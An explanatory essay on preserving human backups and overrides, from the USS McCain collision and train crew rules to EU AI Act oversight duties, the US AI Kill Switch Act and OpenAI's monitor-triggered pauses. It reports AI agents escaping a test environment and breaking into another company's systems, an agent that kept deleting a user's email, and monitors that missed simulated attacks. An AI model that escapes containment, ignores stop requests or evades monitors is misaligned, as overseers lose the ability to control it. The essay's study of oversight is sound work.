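On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned across the path of a tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and did more than $100 million of damage to the destroyer. The crew believed they had lost steering, but it was working.

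The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, and ordered a sailor at the next console to take the throttles. While transferring them on the touchscreens, the crew accidentally transferred the steering too. The helmsman's controls then had no effect, and the ship began to turn left. The captain ordered the crew to slow down, but the throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked on the screen, so the sailor slowed only the left shaft, which made the ship turn more sharply. With two physical levers, the sailor could have seen and felt that one was ahead of the other. The crew had about three minutes to work out what had happened, and regained control too late.

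The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the touchscreen had deprived the sailor of that feedback. It mainly blamed poor Navy oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The ship was also using its steering system's backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard by letting one console take the steering from another without confirmation.

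In August 2019, the Navy said it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with these touchscreens, starting in 2020. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the shipbuilding programme, said sailors had asked for the throttles in surveys. The Navy could act without a rating or a regulator because it chose the equipment, employed the users and bore most of the loss. Even so, it had not properly tested the screens with tired or newly transferred crews before the collision.

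The Navy has also brought back training in celestial navigation, in which a navigator finds a ship's position to within a mile or two by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. It had largely stopped teaching this to officers by 2006 because GPS was easier and much more accurate. It restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the US Naval Academy in 2015, partly because of concern about attacks on satellites and computers.

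The academy began with about three hours of lessons in celestial navigation. For a class of 1,100 students, that is 3,300 hours of student time a year, which is little for a fallback that jamming can't affect. But three hours can only introduce the method, so officers also have to practise at sea. A sextant is also no use under thick cloud.

### The second person on a train

Most US freight trains carry an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who helps watch for signals and walks back along the train if something breaks. In April 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. A railway that wants to run trains with one crew member generally has to apply and submit a risk assessment, though the terms are easier for some small railways that already ran trains that way.

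The FRA had proposed a similar rule in 2016, but admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, under a new administration, and at the same time tried to override state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and the agency started work on a rule again. Railways challenged the 2024 rule in court soon after the FRA issued it.

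Railways argue that automation has taken over much of the conductor's safety work. Since the end of 2020, automatic train control has covered about 57,500 miles of US track. It brakes a train that is about to pass a stop signal or go too fast. The railways want to put some conductors in trucks, where each could serve several trains and work more regular hours. They also point out that one-person freight crews are common in Europe, although European trains are much shorter.

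The unions answer that automatic control does not repair a broken coupling or notice everything a second person would. If a two-mile train stops across every road in a town, a conductor on board can start separating the cars so that an ambulance can pass, while a conductor in a truck may be an hour away. The engineer may also stay more alert with company, as pilots do.

Both sides cite the July 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. An engineer working alone parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope and applied too few handbrakes. Firefighters later put out a fire on the locomotive and shut down its engine, so the air brakes gradually lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. A colleague might have insisted on more handbrakes or agreed that there were enough.

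Such rare disasters largely decide whether a conductor is worth the cost. Suppose a conductor costs $600 a trip and ordinary accidents cost an average of $200 a trip. Preventing all of those accidents would not justify the wage. But if one trip in a million also ends in a $1 billion disaster, the expected loss rises from $200 to $1,200 a trip, and the conductor is worth the money if he or she prevents more than half of it. Ordinary accident statistics contain almost no evidence about whether a conductor would prevent that much, so the FRA's admission in 2016 is not surprising.

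#### Safety or jobs?

A labour rule can outlive its purpose. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the fire. Diesel locomotives don't, but union agreements kept firemen on them for decades. By 1963 the rule mainly protected jobs, and that year an arbitration board let railways eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines.

A crew rule is more likely to protect safety if the extra person has an urgent task that neither the rest of the crew nor a machine can do, and regularly practises it. One way to judge whether a union wants the rule for safety is to ask what it would accept instead. If it would still demand the same number of people alongside a machine proven to do the task, it is probably trying to protect jobs. Likewise, a railway that is serious about moving conductors to trucks should be willing to show, before it removes anybody from the cab, how quickly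 the trucks reach stopped trains.

The case for keeping the conductor is stronger than the case for keeping the fireman, because someone still has to walk the length of the train. The evidence that this person must ride in the locomotive is weaker, particularly on short routes near a town.

Protecting workers' income separately makes the dispute easier to judge. In 2025, Union Pacific promised members of SMART-TD, the largest US rail union, work for the rest of their careers if its merger with Norfolk Southern went ahead. With such a guarantee, a union no longer has to defend a job in the cab to protect its current members. But the guarantee ends when those careers do, and it doesn't by itself keep a second person on the train.

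### Six ways to keep a backup

These cases and those from other industries involve six main levers. Each puts the cost on somebody different and leaves something unprotected.

| Lever | Who pays | What it may fail to preserve | How it erodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Every firm, then its customers | Skill and attention, unless the law requires practice | Exemptions, narrow interpretation, repeal |
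| Burden of proof | Whoever wants to remove the control | Safer designs that have little data behind them | Regulators treat a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety |
| Ratings | Manufacturers, then buyers | Controls that buyers rarely notice or that protect other people | Manufacturers earn the same points elsewhere |
| Labour agreement | Employers, then customers | The worker's skill | Buyouts, retirement, weaker bargaining power |
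| Liability and insurance | Firms, through damages and premiums | Protection against losses larger than the firm's assets and cover | Bankruptcy, low limits, insurers that don't inspect |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | A community of users | Annual budget cuts |

A mandate stops firms from gaining an advantage by going without a control, as Rule 15c3-5 did for checks on trading orders. It works best when an inspector can easily check compliance. It is much easier to check that a machine has an emergency stop than that a crew can run a pipeline by hand. The 2018 timing law also shows that a duty on a government department achieves little without funding.

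If a control can't be removed until someone proves it is unnecessary, it stays in place while the evidence is missing. Minimum-crew certification keeps airline pilots in the cockpit this way. How well the rule works depends on who judges the evidence. An independent reviewer might still have agreed that the country could do without Loran, but the decision would not have affected the reviewer's own budget.

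Ratings rely on buyers, so they suit features that buyers care about, such as the physical buttons that car ratings now reward. A labour agreement gives an organised group a reason to notice when a control is disappearing. The pilots' association played a similar role for the VOR network, though it is not a union. Loran's users were scattered and had little influence.

#### Does liability work?

Liability gives a firm little reason to keep a backup if the firm could not pay the damages. The railway at Lac-Mégantic had C$25 million of liability insurance and went bankrupt within weeks of the disaster. Victims and creditors eventually shared a fund of about C$450 million, most of it from other companies that settled claims.

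Requiring firms to show that they can pay for the harm they cause has reduced harm in at least one industry. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover the cost of cleaning up their wells, some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry and environmental problems fell sharply. This is good evidence that such requirements can change firms' behaviour, but it doesn't show that firms would keep a particular override, since they may find cheaper ways to reduce their risk or stop the dangerous work.

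Insurance encourages a firm to keep a fallback only if the insurer checks the fallback before setting the premium. The Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, found little evidence in 2021 that cyber insurance was improving companies' security. Insurers had trouble measuring the risk and, for years, competed by selling cheap cover with few conditions. It is therefore too early to rely on insurers to make firms keep manual controls in plants or controls for stopping AI agents.

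After Lac-Mégantic, Canada raised the minimum insurance for railways that carry dangerous goods, to as much as C$1 billion for those carrying the most. It also charged crude oil shippers C$1.65 a tonne for a compensation fund. Both measures make more money available after a disaster, but the levy depends only on tonnage. A shipper pays the same whether its train has one crew member or two, so the levy gives it no reason to prefer the safer railway.

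Combining several kinds of support can help a backup last. The VOR network has public money, an organised group of users, and a rule that makes commercial operators carry a second system, but it still has not secured the money for new beacons.

### Designing a backup that people keep

#### Use it in normal work

People who use a backup every week stay in practice and complain when it breaks. Parkinson and colleagues proposed a single receiver with one display for GPS and eLoran. GPS would keep the eLoran readings accurate, and the receiver would switch to eLoran automatically when GPS failed, so the navigator would not need a second set of skills.

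Automatic switching works for a position shown on a screen, but not for tasks that people must do themselves. A crew should practise those tasks by hand, at quiet times and with the ordinary safeguards on. The *McCain* had its steering in backup mode, without the safeguard of a confirmation step, in one of the world's busiest shipping areas, which was a bad time and place to lack it.

#### Shrink it before abolishing it

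The FAA's most useful decision was to define the service before choosing which beacons to close. "Land within 100 nautical miles without GPS" is a standard pilots can understand and an auditor can check. Other industries could do the same. A pipeline company, for example, might commit to moving a fifth of its normal flow under manual control within 24 hours, rather than running the whole line, and then work out how many people and stations it needs.

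A reduced backup still needs money for replacement parts. If an agency saves $35 million a year by closing beacons and spends all of it elsewhere, the remaining beacons will wear out together. Setting aside part of the saving for parts would make the reduction look less attractive in the first year's budget but would show more accurately how much it saves.

#### Share the cost

A small charge on everyone could have paid for Loran. Running it cost $37 million a year, or about 12 cents for each of the roughly 307 million people then living in the United States. Similarly, a levy on every firm in an industry would prevent any one of them from saving money by leaving the others to maintain the backup.

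When firms share a backup and each pays a fixed fee, each has less reason to reduce its own risk. A fairer fee would be higher for firms that could do more damage and lower for those that perform well in tests.

#### Test it on a schedule

The US government runs tests that make GPS unreliable in selected areas, and warns pilots in advance. Pilots who plan to fly there need another suitable way to navigate. Each test is a chance to check whether the backup works, if somebody records which aircraft had trouble and why.

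A fixed schedule makes it harder for a manager to put off a drill until the budget improves, though the exact day can still be a surprise. Somebody outside the department that pays for the backup should also see the drill results, since that department has a reason to pass a weak system or to dismiss a good one as useless.

#### Make actions reversible

A late override is much more useful if somebody can still undo the machine's actions. If an AI agent can only move emails to a bin that empties after 30 days, rather than delete them at once, its user has a month to notice a mistake. For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending a message, a program can wait ten minutes so that the user can cancel without having to approve each one. A delay suits a newsletter better than an urgent warning, and it would not work for a trading firm that relies on speed.

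Slowing a ship in crowded water or a train near a town gives people more time to correct an error before it causes a collision, which can't be undone. The crew of the *McCain* did recover the steering, and with a few more minutes they might have avoided the tanker.

The decision to remove a backup can be reversible too. In 2006, the government's options included mothballing the Loran stations. Instead, the Coast Guard blew up the 1,350-foot tower at Port Clarence, Alaska, less than three months after the shutdown began. In 2014, Congress told the Coast Guard to stop dismantling the remaining stations in case the country wanted them for a new backup.

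## What do laws on AI oversight and off switches require?

A company that uses AI agents to handle refunds may need three kinds of human control. An employee needs to be able to stop an agent that has started paying the wrong people. Somebody competent needs to judge the agents' work and have the authority to overrule it. If the underlying model turns out to be dangerous, its developer needs to be able to shut it down for every customer at once. People call all of these "human oversight" or a "kill switch", but the duties fall on different parties, and a law that requires one control may not require the others. Each duty is more likely to be useful if it applies to every competitor, if somebody tests the control in use, and if customers can keep working after a shutdown.

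### A user's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires a stop procedure only in systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that tidies an inbox isn't in that class, so the act would not have helped Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent kept deleting her email. The main U.S. proposal, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to be able to cut off an account, but the developer would control the switch.

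Some businesses get a stop control by contract. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says companies want such terms because the AI runs on somebody else's computers, so they cannot shut it down themselves. Software companies have also begun to sell stop controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the passwords and other credentials the agent needs, so unlike Yue's messages, it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The company claims the stop order works even if the agent tries to evade it.

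Contracts mostly protect customers who are large enough to negotiate. A law could give every customer a stop button, as machinery law already does for factory workers. An inspector could test the button in minutes by giving an agent a long task and pressing it. Using it would stop one agent and leave the customer's others running. Lawmakers have instead concentrated on oversight by employers and shutdown by developers, which are harder to test and more disruptive to use.

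### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

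Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the act calls automation bias;
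- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as employers, banks and public bodies. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Authority matters as much as training, because an employee who spots a mistake but needs a manager's permission to correct it can't override the system alone.

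The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception can remove the second check where people may need it most, because a mistaken match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

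None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before the first deadline and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a fair argument, since a company cannot easily comply with a duty to make oversight "effective" if nobody has said how to measure effectiveness.

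Another provision could weaken the duties for longer than the delay. A system already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies. If a hiring program first goes on sale on 1 December 2027, its provider can sell the same version years later without meeting Article 14, while a rival that launches two days later must comply at once. Most software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but until then providers have a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would make oversight easier. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

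The same regulation exempts AI in machinery from Article 14 and directs the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. It also softens a general duty to train staff, so employers must support their workers' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter duty to assign competent people remains only for high-risk systems, so employees who supervise agents that are not high-risk have less protection.

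Article 14 also does not require the deployer to keep another way of doing the work. Suppose a bank's AI handles 1,000 credit applications a day, and the bank has kept five employees who can each assess 20 a day by hand. If they stop the system, the backlog grows by 900 applications a day. The employees have a working stop button and the authority to press it, but they will probably hesitate unless the fault is obvious.

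### Does the law test whether oversight works?

An inspector could use a checklist to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives example items: the overseer has been trained, the overseer has been told about automation bias, and there is a stop button. The inspector could instead have people supervise the system for a set time and count how many of its errors they notice and correct. The checklist takes little effort but gives little evidence of whether oversight prevents harm. The trial measures this, but it needs expert staff, its results may not apply to another workplace, and it may have to be repeated when the software or the staff change.

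Article 14 does not specify which method to use. Langer and colleagues expect standards bodies to settle on something between the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Checking controls against a list can give a misleading result. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with coding agents, every tester had a permission prompt, so the control would have passed, but most testers approved a dangerous command.

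Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty on automation bias as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They argue that this would misread the article, which requires oversight to be effective. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a person must check in an hour and influences how tired that person is. The act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, though Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read it into the deployer's duties as well.

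Proving a violation would be hard. One bad decision does not show that a person relied too much on the machine, since careful people make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who review the working conditions, for example by checking when the person approved each decision. Someone who approved 200 decisions in an hour would have spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

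Planted errors would give better evidence. Suppose a bank wants its reviewers to catch 80 percent of wrong refusals. One miss doesn't show that a reviewer falls short, because a reviewer who meets that standard still misses one in five. But if the bank plants 20 wrong refusals over a month, such a reviewer has less than a one in a million chance of catching five or fewer. At ten minutes a case, the test takes a little over three hours of the reviewer's time.

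This works only if people agree on what an error is. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats the result as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of another's. If four of ten men and three of ten women get an interview, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result counts as unfair. A recruiter who has read all 20 applications may still think the choices were fair. Testing should therefore begin with clear mistakes, such as refusing an applicant because of someone else's debts.

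A test should also penalise needless overrides, because providers who worry about automation bias may design screens that encourage people to reject good advice. Those rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems.

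The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules for large AI companies. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce answers or actions), end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The department would have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards for how to do this, so companies could have to follow the rules before they had the guidance.

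A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include a system that sabotages a lawful shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended. If the department decides that an incident has occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

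Fines would reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, such as by defying an order. Either fine could exceed the daily revenue of the smallest company covered, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system. But a company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so if an order stopped all those sales, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which makes open defiance less likely.

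#### Who would have to comply?

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These thresholds spare small firms, but they can miss dangerous systems. A model that goes on sale in January has no revenue from the previous year, so on a literal reading the duty would not apply during its first year, when people know least about how it behaves. If computing prices halve, a model that needed $150 million of computing would also fall below the cost threshold. The department would have to update the definitions every year and could close both gaps.

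The exclusion for tests is more deliberate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", while the July break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill does not say that a test ends once the agents get out, though one could argue for that reading. Developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it. A clearer rule would exempt what happens inside the test environment and cover anything that reaches somebody else's computers.

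A developer's off switch also can't stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed advanced chips that would run only with valid authorisation, according to Axios. Such chips could stop a copy without the developer's help, but countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip. Until then, a rule for hosted services won't cover some competitors.

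#### Who would check the switch?

After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department would have to verify this by audit, inspection or similar means. The bill does not require regular drills. It also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch might discover a defect on the day it needs to use the switch, and then argue that it has 30 days to fix it.

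A developer could run a drill on part of its service, for example by cutting off 1 percent of its traffic for ten minutes without warning its operators. It could then measure how long the shutdown took and how many customers' work moved safely elsewhere. The department might be able to require such drills under its power to make companies "maintain" the capability, but an explicit duty to run them would be safer.

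### What a shutdown costs everybody else

When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated response that starts with slowing a system or disabling one of its abilities. It would also have to consider moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. These are among the most sensible parts of the bill, because shutting down a system does more harm once people depend on it. But the department would only have to consider them, so companies would have no duty to provide a backup unless the department imposed one.

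A backup can determine whether anyone uses the off switch. Suppose 10,000 businesses rely on a model and each would lose $50,000 a day without it, so a shutdown would cost them $500 million a day. If officials see a one-in-ten chance that the model will do $2 billion of damage that day, the expected damage is $200 million, and on these figures they should leave it running. If a backup cuts each business's loss to $5,000, the shutdown would cost $50 million and be worthwhile, even though the model is no more dangerous than before.

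An earlier version of the model is probably the easiest backup to provide, since customers' software already works with something similar. It helps only if it does not have the same fault, and the developer must keep it ready to run. Another company's model is less likely to have the fault, but that company may lack the capacity to take on the extra work. Suppose one developer handles 40 percent of all AI work, and its rivals, who handle the rest, could take on a tenth more than they do now. If that developer's models were shut down, the rivals could absorb only 15 percent of the displaced work.

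Customers can also prepare for a shutdown by keeping manual procedures to fall back on, as Norsk Hydro's smelters did. The bill would require a company to notify its users of an order as far as practicable, but a hospital or bank with only an hour's notice could not train its staff in time. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned of continuity problems for businesses. That risk is a good reason to require backups, but it is a weak argument against having a switch, because a model can also fail without a government order.

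### Support, objections and progress in Congress

Supporters of a bill to require kill switches say that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies that can stop their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets, just as "brakes are the reason cars go fast." This may be true where customers would bear the losses themselves, but customer demand is less likely to make a developer pay to protect outsiders, who don't sign the contract.

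Lieu's office also says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. The government therefore already has some power to do this, and the bill would add a clearer procedure with a right of appeal. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose model off the market (The Next Web, 2026). Even when a government can legally order a withdrawal, the developer may not be able to carry it out quickly.

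Bhargava expects some opposition because an off switch is costly and burdensome to build and existing systems may lack one. She also notes that the bill would let the government decide when to use the switch, whereas businesses want a control they can use for their own reasons. Neither objection seems decisive for companies with at least $500 million in revenue from a system, but the cost of adding a switch to older systems may justify giving these companies more than 90 days.

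In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to promptly shut down all the copies they controlled, and to take account of the disruption a shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anybody used them for something risky. The same objection applies to the thresholds in H.R. 9917, although that bill would let the federal government order a shutdown only after an incident.

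At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the House. He would also have to reconcile the bill with other AI bills, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

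### Half an hour to decide

OpenAI has changed its shutdown procedures without waiting for a law. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes software that scans a model's written reasoning and alerts staff when it finds signs of dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which should help staff who might otherwise hesitate to interrupt expensive work.

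Thirty minutes may still be too long. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so a 30-minute delay would have cost it $300 million. OpenAI is therefore building a system to end a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert within a short time, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. These procedures cover the company's internal training and tests, and would not by themselves stop a model that customers were using.

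Software could also pause the work first and let people decide afterwards. Suppose the monitor raises 50 severe false alarms and one real alarm a year. If staff need 30 minutes to clear each false alarm, those pauses interrupt work for 25 hours a year, and the real incident stops as soon as the monitor detects it. That seems acceptable for research, since researchers can usually resume a test later. If a model runs a hospital's appointments, 25 hours of interruptions would be much harder to accept without a backup.

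An automatic stop also depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the July break-in, but it used lessons from that incident to improve the monitor, so this is weak evidence about the next one. Anthropic tested a monitor for an earlier Claude model against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. An automatic switch connected to that monitor would not have stopped the 20 it missed, though ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to detect than attacks specially designed for a test.

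People would still decide in advance which behaviour triggers a stop, how certain the monitor must be, and who may restart the system, much as risk departments at trading firms set limits on orders. They could take their time over these decisions and ask for a second opinion. But this also creates a new way for the override to weaken. If false alarms keep interrupting profitable work, somebody may raise the threshold for a stop a little each month. The switch would still pass every test of whether it can stop the machine, even as it became less likely to do so.

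OpenAI's rules are voluntary, so a competitor with a less sensitive alarm could lose less time to interruptions. H.R. 9917 would not prevent this, since it sets no standard for monitoring and gives companies 15 days to report an incident that might be over in minutes. A law could require an automatic pause for the most dangerous behaviour and leave the restart to a named person. It could also make companies record and explain every change to the alarm's threshold, so an inspector could see whether the alarm had become less sensitive since the last visit.
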